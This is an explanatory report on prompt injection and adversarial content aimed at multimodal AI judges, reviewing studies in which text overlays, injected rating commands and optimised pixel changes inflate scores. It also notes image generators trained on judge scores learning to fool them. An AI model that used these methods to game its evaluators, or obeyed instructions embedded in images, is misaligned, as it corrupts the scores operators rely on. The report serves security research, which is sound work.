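# Prompt injection and adversarial content in multimodal AI judges

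## How a multimodal judge turns a submission into a score

A multimodal judge is an AI model that reads images (or audio or video) as well as text and returns a score, a ranking or a verdict. Most are general-purpose vision-language models given marking instructions. The evaluated party is whoever produces the submission and gains from its score, such as an author, a litigant, a model developer or a model in training. Because this party decides what the judge reads, it can use prompt injection, which means placing text in the material a model processes so that the model follows it as an instruction. It can also write a misleading caption onto a picture, or alter pixels by amounts that people hardly notice.

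Much of the research concerns image generators. Benchmark designers long relied on CLIPScore, which measures how closely an image and its caption match inside a model called CLIP. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) points out that CLIP can treat a caption as a bag of words, and so fail to distinguish a horse eating grass from grass eating a horse. A model that can answer questions about a picture does better, and costs far less than human raters. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of generated images by OpenAI's GPT-4o with human ratings and found a rank correlation of about 0.4, against 0.45 between human raters. That level of agreement was enough to make such judges a common way of ranking generators.

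Other uses carry higher stakes. Moderation systems use a judge to check whether an image complies with a written safety policy. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers also use judges' scores as rewards when training new image generators. A generator trained this way can learn to produce images that the judge mistakenly scores highly. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) examines multimodal models that review scientific papers, including their figures.

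Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write all of these arrangements as one function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model, $X_n$ the set of $n$ submissions, $C$ the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and $R$ the result. With $n=1$ the judge gives an absolute score, with $n=2$ it compares a pair, and with larger $n$ it ranks a list. The evaluated party supplies the content of $X_n$, and the judge's operator supplies $C$. The model receives both as a single sequence, even though the notation separates them.

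### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. An image must also be converted into vectors of the same length before the model can use it. A separate neural network, the vision encoder, does most of this conversion.

Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, converts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 256 vectors called visual tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder cuts the image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection then converts the remaining 256 vectors to the width that the language model expects, and they enter the model as part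 of its prompt.

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models work the same way, but with different numbers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network, the merger, that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. The formula in *VTCBench* (2025) gives 784 tokens for the same square image. The token count probably affects how small a line of text the judge can still read.

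*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) gives the general form. Let $x_v$ be the image, $f_{vis}$ the encoder, $f_w$ the projection and $e_p$ the vectors of the text prompt. Then

$$e_v = f_w(f_{vis}(x_v)), \qquad e = [e_v;\, e_p]$$

The semicolon stands for concatenation. The language model generates its answer from the joined sequence $e$ one token at a time, with each token depending on everything before it. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in the Qwen 2.5 VL models go into the context like any other token embedding.

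Lin and colleagues observe that LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many judging studies, places the image tokens before the question, and that in a model of this type a token can draw only on the tokens before it. When such a model acts as a judge, the submitted image therefore affects how the model represents the question and its rubric, but the question cannot affect how the model represents the image.

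Words in a picture are processed the same way. Developers train their models extensively to read signs, forms and scanned pages. Qwen3-VL's training data included about 30 million images that Alibaba collected for OCR (optical character recognition, the extraction of written words from an image), about as many synthetic ones in further languages, and millions of PDF files. As a result, a photograph of a sentence carries much of the sentence's meaning into the sequence. An ordinary text filter can't inspect that sentence unless the operator runs separate OCR software, because the sentence never passes through the system as a string of characters.

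### Why nothing in the sequence reliably marks the author

Developers try to record where each part of a chat model's input came from. They use role tags, which mark the start and end of the operator's instructions, the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. But the tags are part of the same stream as the content they mark, and the model has to learn from training what authority to give them.

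Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well that learning works. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to tell the roles apart from a model's internal states. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could pick up only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation in which passages of model reasoning were tagged as user text. On average, the classifiers gave an 85% probability that these passages were the model's own reasoning and a 2% probability that they came from the user, so the style of the passages had outweighed their tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

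Those experiments used text, so applying their results to words inside pictures is an inference, and one result suggests that models treat typed and drawn instructions differently. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six vision-language models a single harmless instruction, and the models followed it almost every time, whether it was typed or drawn in an image. When a typed instruction contradicted a drawn one, all six mostly followed the typed one. A judge's typed rubric therefore has some advantage over a contrary command drawn in a submitted image. But this preference doesn't hold every time, and it helps only when the two conflict. It doesn't protect against a caption that describes the picture falsely, because such a caption doesn't contradict the rubric.

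Security researchers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database treats the form's contents as data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that map instructions and data into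 one vector space without enforced separation. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks succeed against a given judge. Delimiters and warnings can still lower that rate, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

### Three judging protocols

A language model outputs tokens, so an operator who wants a score needs a rule for converting them into a number. The judging protocol consists of this rule and the questions put to the judge. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) sort current protocols into three families. How much an evaluated party gains from a given manipulation depends on which family the judge uses.

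**The probability of "Yes".** The operator asks one question about the whole image and reads off how likely the model is to answer "Yes":

$$s = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid v, q)$$

where $v$ is the image and $q$ the question. The best-known example is VQAScore, from Lin and colleagues, which asks whether the figure shows the given text and requests a yes or no. It remains in service: *DEPICT* (2026), a recent metric for image generators, uses the VQAScore prompt for the holistic part of its score.

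Before it outputs a token, the model assigns every candidate a raw number, the logit. If only the two answers count, the score depends on nothing except the gap between their logits:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})}}$$

The formula is exact only if the protocol leaves out other words, because the model gives them a little probability too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator had to draw two green boats beside a pier and drew grey ones. The judge's "Yes" logit exceeds its "No" logit by 0.5, so the image scores 0.62. If manipulation raises the gap to 1.5, the score becomes 0.82, and the image overtakes a rival generator's unaltered image that scored 0.75. The same increase in the gap raises the score most when the judge is uncertain. For an image that already scores highly, raising the gap from 3 to 4 moves the score only from 0.95 to 0.98.

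**Many small questions.** The operator, usually with the help of a language model, breaks the criterion into parts, obtains a sub-score $s_i$ for each, and combines them:

$$s = \text{Agg}(s_1, \ldots, s_n)$$

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a careful version. Each question covers one fact, and the score is the average of the answers. For the boats, the questions might be whether there are boats, whether there are two, whether they are green, whether there is a pier, and whether the boats lie beside it. Because the boats are grey, the image fails one of the five questions and scores 80 out of 100. If the word "green" painted on a grey hull changes that one answer, the score rises to 100.

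The method also skips questions that no longer apply. If there are no boats, it does not ask about their colour. Some answers therefore affect the score more than others. For example, if skipped questions count as failures, an image of an empty pier would score 20. An attacker who gets the judge to accept that boats are present would gain 20 points at once and also reopen the three questions it had skipped.

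The rule for averaging sub-scores also affects how much a submission gains by hiding a failure. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports results with both arithmetic and geometric means on GenEval2, a benchmark whose official judge is Qwen3-VL-8B. A single low sub-score reduces the geometric mean more, so hiding that failure from the judge also raises it more. For example, if four sub-scores are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.74 and the geometric mean is 0.58. Raising the low sub-score to 0.9 brings both means to 0.9, a gain of 0.16 for the arithmetic mean and 0.32 for the geometric mean.

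**A written rating.** Here the operator tells the model to act as an evaluator, and software extracts the number from its reply:

$$s \leftarrow F(v, p_{\text{judge}})$$

with $F$ the model and $p_{\text{judge}}$ the judge's prompt. The prompt in *MINOS* (2025) requests a short analysis and then a rating from 1 to 5. Ku and colleagues' VIEScore likewise has the model write a rationale before its scores, which run from 0 to 10. Some of these, $\alpha_i$, measure how well the image fits the request, and others, $\beta_i$, its visual quality. The overall score is

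$$O = \sqrt{\min(\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_i)\,\cdot\,\min(\beta_1, \ldots, \beta_i)}$$

With fit scores of 8 and 4 and quality scores of 7 and 9, the overall score is the square root of 4 × 7, about 5.3, because only the lower score in each pair counts. Raising the 8 to a 10 changes nothing, but raising the 4 to a 7 brings the overall score to 7. An evaluated party that knows the formula can therefore work out which weakness to hide.

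Asking the judge for a rationale gives people something to check, but it isn't an obvious safeguard. The judge writes the rationale first and bases the rating on it, so a false statement copied from the image into the rationale can support a high rating. For the operator, a written rating has a practical advantage over the probability of "Yes" because it changes only in whole steps. A slight shift inside the model may leave an 8 unchanged, whereas the probability responds to every small change, so an attacker can use it to improve an attack gradually.

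### What the evaluated party can change, and what it can know

Wang and colleagues state the threat model, the set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, for the image case. The attacker makes the image and has full control over it. The reference text or safety policy, the judge's prompt, the rubric and the scoring rule are all fixed, and so is the model. The attacker's aim is to find the change $T$ that gives the highest score:

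$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; J(T(v), t)$$

where $J$ is the judge and $t$ the text that the image should match. Score inflation is the rise in score from the clean submission to the manipulated one, $J(T(v), t) - J(v, t)$. Some studies give an attack success rate instead, the share of manipulated submissions that meet the study's own criterion of success. Because those criteria differ, a 60% in one study and a 40% in another may describe equally strong attacks.

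The evaluated party cannot edit the prompt, but Wang and colleagues assume that the party has read it. This is realistic for public benchmarks, which publish their protocols so that others can reproduce the results. It is less realistic for a court, journal or recruiter that keeps its prompt private, because the party must then prepare its submission without knowing the exact wording.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker can use the judge's weights and gradients to calculate how each pixel should change to raise the score. A black-box attacker lacks this access and, depending on the system, may be able to submit trial versions and compare the results or may get only one attempt. A transfer attack falls between the two, because the attacker computes it on one model and hopes it will also affect another. Wang and colleagues call transfer between related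 models grey-box, for example from a small public model to a larger one of the same family. Transfer to unrelated commercial models is much harder. Their method, computed on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, raised GPT-5's ratings by less than one point out of 100.

Developers competing on image-generation benchmarks often have white-box access to the judge. The official judge of GenEval2, for example, is a model that anyone can download, so a developer can have it on its own machines, along with the questions and the averaging rule.

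The usual protections for AI systems fit this threat poorly. An output filter on a chatbot looks for recognisable harm, such as weapon instructions or stolen passwords. A judge under attack returns "Yes" or "9", just as it would for excellent work. To detect a false 9, a filter would need the correct score, which is what the judge is there to determine. David C recommends restricting what a system can do and watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker's early attempts. This is sound advice for an agent that sends email, but a judge may only be able to give a score, and every score on the scale is permitted. On the input side, *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that the classifiers and statistical filters used in practice against prompt injection examine text but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

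### Three routes to a false score

Researchers attacked text judges before they attacked image judges. Al Masoud and colleagues list two 2024 studies among the early work. Raina and colleagues tested the adversarial robustness of language models used as assessors, and Shi and colleagues built a prompt injection that makes a judge select the attacker's chosen response. Attackers wrote some text attacks by hand and generated others by optimisation, and both methods worked. Text judges were also unreliable without an attacker, since the order of two answers could affect which one they preferred. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of whether visual manipulation can systematically inflate a judge's scores. Wang and colleagues extended the question to all three protocols and to safety judging in 2026.

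In images, an attacker has a choice of routes, and each exploits a different weakness.

A text overlay consists of words drawn on an image that describe or label it without commanding the judge. When Hwang and colleagues wrote the instruction given to the image generator across the resulting picture, their judges gave higher scores to images that had not improved. The method derives from the typographic attack, in which written words make a vision model misread an object. The judge still does roughly what its operator wanted, which is to look for signs that the image matches the request, but it counts the written claim as one of those signs.

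Text in a submission can also instruct the judge what to do or which score to give. This attack succeeds when the model follows the submission instead of the rubric. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, embedded such instructions in ordinary photographs and redirected a commercial model without access to its weights. Reading an instruction and following it are separate abilities. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a small preliminary test in which every model could report the words in an image, but only the larger ones followed them as instructions. A small judge that does not follow injected instructions may therefore still accept a false caption. Prompting the judge not to follow instructions in the image does not address such a caption, because it contains no instruction.

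The remaining route uses no legible words. An adversarial perturbation is a small pixel change, computed by optimisation, that alters a model's output while the image looks nearly the same to people. The attacker limits how far any pixel value may move, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, and searches within that limit for the change $\delta$ that most favours the desired answer. Wang and colleagues optimise towards "Yes" answers to a list of small questions about the picture, and the altered image also receives inflated scores under protocols that don't include those questions. A human moderator who opens the file would probably find nothing wrong with it, though they would easily see a sentence painted across a photograph.

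## Words drawn on an image that the judge takes as evidence

### The typographic attack on CLIP

The weakness behind text overlays first drew attention in CLIP, the model on which CLIPScore relies. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh (2021) found that some individual units inside CLIP react to one concept in several forms. One unit, for example, reacts both to pictures of piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. Such units leave the model open to typographic attacks. In one of the paper's examples, the word "iPod" is written eight times over a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, CLIP also classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note, and a poodle as a piggy bank because of dollar signs in the picture.

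CLIP's training explains much of this. The model consists of two networks. One converts an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, and the other converts a caption $t$ into a vector $g(t)$. During training, CLIP receives a batch of images with their captions, and an algorithm adjusts both networks until each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption and away from the others. To classify a new image, the user supplies a list of candidate captions, and CLIP gives caption $t_k$ the probability

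$$P(t_k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f(x), g(t_k))/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(f(x), g(t_j))/\tau\right)}$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors align and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the model prefers the best match.

This training objective doesn't distinguish between an object and its name. On the web, a photograph of a bottle labelled "ketchup" probably has a caption that mentions ketchup, so reading the label is an easy and usually correct way to find the right caption. In 2021, OpenAI similarly attributed the weakness to joint training on images and text. The candidate captions also contribute to the error. If they include "apple" and "iPod" but not "apple with a note stuck to it", the model can't give the accurate answer. In informal tests soon afterwards, better-worded captions reduced the error considerably, which suggests that the image's vector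 still contained information about the apple.

A multimodal judge generates language, so it can describe an apple with a note stuck to it, but it has learned from data in which the words in a picture are usually true of the picture. It also can't ignore those words, because some requests call for a poster or a shop sign with particular wording. The party being evaluated knows which words would help. When the judge is asked whether an image matches a published prompt, the most useful text to add to the image is the prompt itself.

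### FRAME: 500 images that mostly miss their instructions

In May 2025 Hwang and colleagues tested whether such captions raise judges' scores. A judge can't overrate an image that already deserves full marks, so they built a benchmark, FRAME, in which many images deliberately don't match their instructions. They picked visual elements at random, such as an animal, a number, a setting and an action, and had GPT-4o write an instruction containing them. They then changed some of the elements and gave the changed instruction to the image generator DALL-E 3. The original instruction might request three flamingos drinking in a meadow, for example, while the image shows four in a rainforest.

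People then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each image matched the original instruction. The benchmark has 500 images, 100 in each of five domains: people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. The ratings averaged 2.57, and 321 images fell in the two lowest bands, between 1 and 3.

The eight judges were four models from OpenAI, three from the open LLaVA family, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Each received the instruction and the image, then returned a number from 0 to 5 without an explanation.

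Of the eight manipulations in the study, three add words:

- The instruction overlay writes the entire generation instruction on the image.
- The keyword overlay writes a single word from the instruction, such as "Cat".
- The authenticity overlay writes "Reference Image", which implies that the picture is the standard for comparison.

The other five draw boxes around objects, raise the brightness, shift the mid-tones, add a black border, or apply a beauty filter to faces. None of the eight makes a picture match its instruction any better.

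The instruction overlay raised the average score of every judge in every domain:

| Judge | People | Animals | Illustrations | Indoor | Outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7.0% | +5.6% | +6.5% | +6.2% | +4.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +4.5% | +4.9% | +3.0% | +10.9% | +3.2% |
| GPT-4o | +14.9% | +7.5% | +16.5% | +44.1% | +14.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.8% | +10.4% | +9.9% | +13.8% | +9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +12.6% | +5.8% | +8.2% | +7.5% | +7.5% |
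| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +39.1% | +109.6% | +51.4% | +107.5% | +39.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | +37.1% | +33.1% | +17.5% | +16.9% | +4.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +28.6% | +43.9% | +23.9% | +4.8% | +13.3% |

A single keyword had a weaker effect but still raised 30 of 32 average scores. Hwang and colleagues did not use it on outdoor scenes, which have no objects to name. The "Reference Image" label raised only 21 of 40 averages, and it lowered GPT-4o's average in all five domains. If lettering alone were enough to raise scores, the label should have worked about as well as the instruction, so the judges apparently respond to what is written about the picture.

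The percentages are relative to the clean score, so the same percentage can represent different point increases. The instruction overlay raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 1.64 and LLaVA-OneVision's average for animals from 3.17 to 4.56. Both are increases of about 44%, but the first is half a point and the second is 1.39 points. GPT-4.1's 7.0% for people is 0.12 of a point.

Inflation doesn't always move a score further from the human one. People gave the animal images an average of 2.52, while GPT-4o gave them 0.67 without the overlay and 0.72 with it. Its inflated score was still far below the human average, even allowing for a scale that starts at 0 instead of 1. By contrast, LLaVA-OneVision rated the indoor scenes at 4.51 before any manipulation, while people gave them 2.48.

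The results also call for caution because Hwang and colleagues tried five text positions for each judge and domain and reported the one with the largest effect. An attacker with only one attempt could not run such a search. Picking the best of five results on the same 100 images also exaggerates the average, and the tables have no error bars, so the smallest increases, such as 0.04 of a point for GPT-4.1-mini on illustrations, could be chance. This selection can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the same search often failed for the "Reference Image" label.

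Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust, but some of their evidence for this is thin. They count a manipulation as successful if it raises a domain's average by any amount. By that measure GPT-4o-mini was the most robust judge, with 22 successes in 34 combinations of domain and manipulation (64.71%), against 23 for GPT-4o (67.65%). The judges differ more clearly in how much their averages rose. Under the instruction overlay, LLaVA-1.5's averages rose by between 39% and 110%, while no OpenAI or Qwen judge's average rose by as much as 17% in any domain, except GPT-4o's on indoor scenes.

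Hand-drawn boxes around the objects raised GPT-4o's average score by 49% for people, 78% for animals and 80% for indoor scenes, far more than any text did. The boxes emphasise that an object is present, even when the number or colour of the objects is wrong.

### Comparisons between two images

Many rankings of image generators depend on which of two images a judge prefers. To test this protocol, Hwang and colleagues generated a second image for every instruction with the same generator and settings. GPT-4.1-mini compared each original with its counterpart in both orders to cancel position effects. Without manipulation, the originals won no more often than their counterparts in four of the five domains. After the researchers wrote each instruction on its original image, the originals won more often in all four.

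The overlay raised GPT-4.1-mini's ratings by 3% to 11%, one of the smallest effects among the judges. A small increase was enough here because the two sets came from the same generator and were about equally good. The top generators on a leaderboard may be similarly close in quality, so a modest bias could decide their order.

Combining two manipulations raised scores slightly more than using one. The best single manipulation raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score for indoor scenes by 17.1%, and the best pair raised it by 22.9%. For animals, the increases were 14.0% and 14.2%. The instruction overlay was part of the best pair in four of the five domains. Most of the inflation remained even when the prompt warned the judge to disregard superficial changes.

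### RobustMLLMJudge: smaller effects on better images

RobustMLLMJudge, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, covers more protocols, and its results for text overlays are less alarming. For image quality, they sampled 750 DALL-E 3 images and their prompts from GenAI-Bench, a public benchmark for image generators. For safety, they used 750 unsafe images from the HADES collection and 1,000 from T2I-RiskyPrompt. Their main judges were LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and they also tested a larger model from each family. They converted all scores to a 100-point scale.

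Their overlay is a translucent layer of text. On the quality images, it repeats the prompt that the image should match, like FRAME's instruction overlay. The table gives the average change in points under six quality protocols. TIFA is an older method based on many small questions, some multiple-choice, and T2I-CompBench++ uses a written rating.

| Protocol | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
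|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | +7.9 | +2.1 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| TIFA | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| VIEScore | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| FRAME's rating prompt | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The only large change was under VQAScore, where the overlay raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average from 63.0 to 70.9. Most of the others are below one point, and some are no bigger than the effect of random speckle, a meaningless change that Wang and colleagues also tested. Speckle raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average by 0.6 under VIEScore and by 0.8 under FRAME's rating prompt, more than the text did. Under the protocols that ask many small questions, speckle left the same model's scores almost unchanged or slightly lower, so the overlay's gains of 0.5 and 0.9 there are more likely to be caused by the text. The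 study's optimised pixel changes had a larger effect than the text under every quality protocol.

The text added to unsafe images was meant to make the judge rate them as safe, but it lowered the average safety score in 11 of 15 comparisons across the two collections and five safety protocols. Each overlay was a harmless scene description taken at random from GenAI-Bench. The largest drop was 6.2 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B under a protocol that combines several yes-or-no questions. The four increases include all three tests of a short rating prompt, but on the HADES images speckle and drawn boxes raised Qwen's score under that prompt by more than the text did. Wang and colleagues also tried a sentence declaring the image free of harmful content, and the safety score fell under four of the five protocols.

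A quality judge checks whether the picture matches a certain text, and the overlay supplies exactly that text. A safety judge checks whether the picture contains something harmful, which an unrelated description of a pleasant scene doesn't address. The declaration of safety does address it, so its failure needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues suspect that explicit talk of safety activates what the model learned in safety training. A judge checking for danger might also react to the words about harm in a sentence that denies it. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

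### What attention maps can show

To explain why text overlays work at all, Wang and colleagues turned to attention maps. As a language model processes a token $i$, it draws on each available token $j$ in proportion to an attention weight:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ are computed from the tokens, $d$ is the dimension of $q$ and $k$, and $o_i$ is the information that token $i$ collects. An image enters the model as a grid of visual tokens, so researchers can colour each region by its weight to map where the model draws its information from.

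Wang and colleagues made their maps with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and FRAME's rating prompt. The weight shifts mainly to the text when text covers an image, and spreads towards the edges when they add a border or boxes. They infer that the judge relies only on reading the words and ignores the scene.

The scores from the same model and prompt don't support such a strong conclusion. The overlaid text matches the request perfectly, so a judge that relied only on it should give nearly full marks. The average score rose just from 81.0 to 81.4, even though much of the attention evidently moved to the lettering.

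This can happen partly because a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its vector $v_j$, and a map shows only the weight. A bright region can therefore contribute little. A model also computes separate weights in many layers and in many parallel units, called attention heads, so any single map selects from these or averages them. The vision encoder has already mixed information from across the image before the language model receives it, so a visual token at the lettering's position may also describe the flamingo behind it. These maps are useful for generating hypotheses about what a judge relies on, but testing one requires changing something inside the model and observing whether the score changes.

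Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, summarises an experiment of that type on CLIP. In the experiment, between 4% and 10% of CLIP's attention heads, located in its late layers, transmitted the information from written words. Disabling them made the model up to 19.6% more robust to typographic attacks and reduced its ordinary accuracy by less than 1%. This is causal evidence that CLIP has a distinct pathway for written words, although CLIP is a classifier and the experiment did not involve a judge.

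Other research does find that judges neglect images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measured how much better models grade answers to questions about images when they are given the image. The gain was below 3% on one benchmark and below 5% on another. However, those judges had a written answer to assess and could reward it for sounding informative. A judge of image generators has only the image to grade, so the finding is only weak evidence about how it would behave.

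### Why the two studies disagree

In FRAME, the instruction overlay doubled some average scores, while a very similar overlay in RobustMLLMJudge had almost no effect under most protocols. The cause must lie mainly in the images or in how the researchers added the text, because two models appear in both studies and RobustMLLMJudge tested them with FRAME's prompt. On a 100-point scale, the overlay raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's average scores by 5 to 24 points in FRAME but lowered its average by 0.6 in RobustMLLMJudge. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the increases were 2 to 5 points in FRAME and 0.1 in RobustMLLMJudge.

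LLaVA-1.5-13B scored FRAME's clean images much lower than GenAI-Bench's, with averages between 13 and 57 out of 100, depending on the domain, compared with 80. An image that already scores well has little left to gain. In FRAME, the overlay raised LLaVA-NeXT-8B's average from 2.72 to 3.73 for people, but only from 3.84 to 4.00 for outdoor scenes. A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large increase, though. GPT-4.1 gave the animal images 1.17 out of 5 without the text and 1.24 with it.

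The average in RobustMLLMJudge may also understate the gain from captioning only the images that fail. If most of the 750 GenAI-Bench images already match their prompts, a caption can help only the remainder, and averaging over all 750 dilutes any gain. An evaluated party would have no reason to write on images that already pass.

The lettering is the other main candidate for explaining the gap. Wang and colleagues made theirs translucent and, unlike Hwang and colleagues, did not pick the best of several positions for each judge. In Shalankin's summary of earlier work on typographic attacks, text size has the most influence on success, followed by position and transparency. Neither FRAME nor RobustMLLMJudge varied opacity while keeping everything else fixed, so it is unknown how much of the gap opacity explains.

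The results in RobustMLLMJudge depend on the scoring protocol and the model. VQAScore reflects small shifts that a written rating would not show, and its single question repeats the overlaid text almost word for word. LLaVA-1.5-7B also started at 63.0, in the range where such scores move most easily.

By a rough calculation, the starting scores explain only a small part of the difference between the two models. If the averages were scores of single images, LLaVA-1.5's rise from 63.0 to 70.9 would correspond to an increase of 0.36 in the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. The same increase would have raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 75.4 to about 81. Its score actually rose to 76.0, an increase of 0.03 in the gap, so Qwen was about a tenth as responsive to the text. LLaVA-1.5 may have responded more because it uses a CLIP encoder, which would bring CLIP's old weakness with it, but neither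 study tested this.

### Newer judges

Two studies from 2026 test text overlays on more recent models, though neither repeats FRAME exactly. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, examined 26 models, among them Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their developers have since succeeded with newer ones. The judges marked written answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10. For 193 of these cases, the researchers drew the question, or keywords from it, on the image. The answer stayed the same, so its mark should have too. With $y$ as the clean mark, $\hat{y}$ as the mark after the change and $S = 10$, they measured stability as the average of

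$$1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\; S - y)}$$

A value of 1 means that no mark changed. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.933, GPT-5.1 0.908 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.903. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest value, 0.767. An answer with a clean mark of 8 can change by at most 7 points, so a stability of 0.908 corresponds to an average shift of about 0.6 points, and 0.767 to about 1.6 points.

Some of this movement is ordinary inconsistency, because most of these judges score the same task slightly differently each time. LLaVA-Critic-7B showed no variation between runs and still reached only 0.864, so the added text must have caused its shifts. The measure counts drops as well as rises, so it can't show whether the text inflated scores. There was also little reason to expect inflation, since the added words repeated the question and contained no praise for the answer. On average, the text shifted the judges'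 scores less than the study's ordinary image transformations did.

Shalankin tested a more direct claim, a rating written on the picture. Six small open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, scored the visual appeal of 700 street photographs from 0 to 10. In the main experiments, the added text was an injected instruction to give a particular rating. On three of the models, Shalankin also tried wordings without a command: a plain score label, a statement that another person had given that score, and the bare fraction.

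The plain label had the strongest effect, stronger even than the command. When the label showed an 8, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 8, which was on average 1.76 points higher than its ratings of the clean photographs. The statement about another person generally had the weakest effect. On Gemma-4-E4B, a low score reduced the rating by 0.28 points when attributed to someone else and by 0.57 points when written as a plain label. The bare fraction had no significant effect on that model.

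## Instructions to the judge written inside an image

A false caption raises a score if the judge believes it. An injected instruction works differently, because the judge has to act on words that its operator never wrote. For that to happen, the lettering must survive the resizing of the image, and the model must read it. The model must then treat the words as a command and not as part of the thing it is assessing. Its reply must also still be a verdict that the operator's software accepts. If $S$, $R$, $O$ and $V$ stand for surviving, reading, obeying and a valid verdict, the attack success rate is

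$$P(\text{success}) = P(S)\;P(R \mid S)\;P(O \mid S, R)\;P(V \mid S, R, O)$$

The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so one small factor is enough to stop most attacks. The formula also shows why a better model can be easier to steer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lettering survives in 90% of images, and that a judge reads 50% of what survives, obeys 20% of what it reads and always returns a valid verdict. The attack succeeds 9% of the time. If a newer model reads 95% of the surviving text and is no more obedient, the rate rises to 17%. If it also obeys 40% of what it reads, the rate reaches 34%. Training a model to disregard instructions from untrusted sources lowers the rate. If it obeys only 2% of the commands it reads, the rate is below 2%, however well it reads.

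Resizing can make an instruction in an image too small for the judge to read. Shrinking a photograph from 3,584 pixels wide to the 896 pixels that Gemma 3 takes reduces 30-pixel-tall letters to 7.5 pixels, about half the height of one patch. Each visual token covers a 56-by-56-pixel square, so a single token would have to represent several lines of this text. A person who opened the original file could still read the text.

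In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions about documents shown as page images. They had inserted a command into the pages telling the model to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. Enlarging the type and raising the page resolution each made the model follow the command over 25 percentage points more often. But lowering the resolution also reduced the model's scores on pages without a command, from 48.7 at the default setting to 42.2 at the coarsest. These scores measure word overlap with a reference answer.

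### Experiments on legible text, 2024 and 2025

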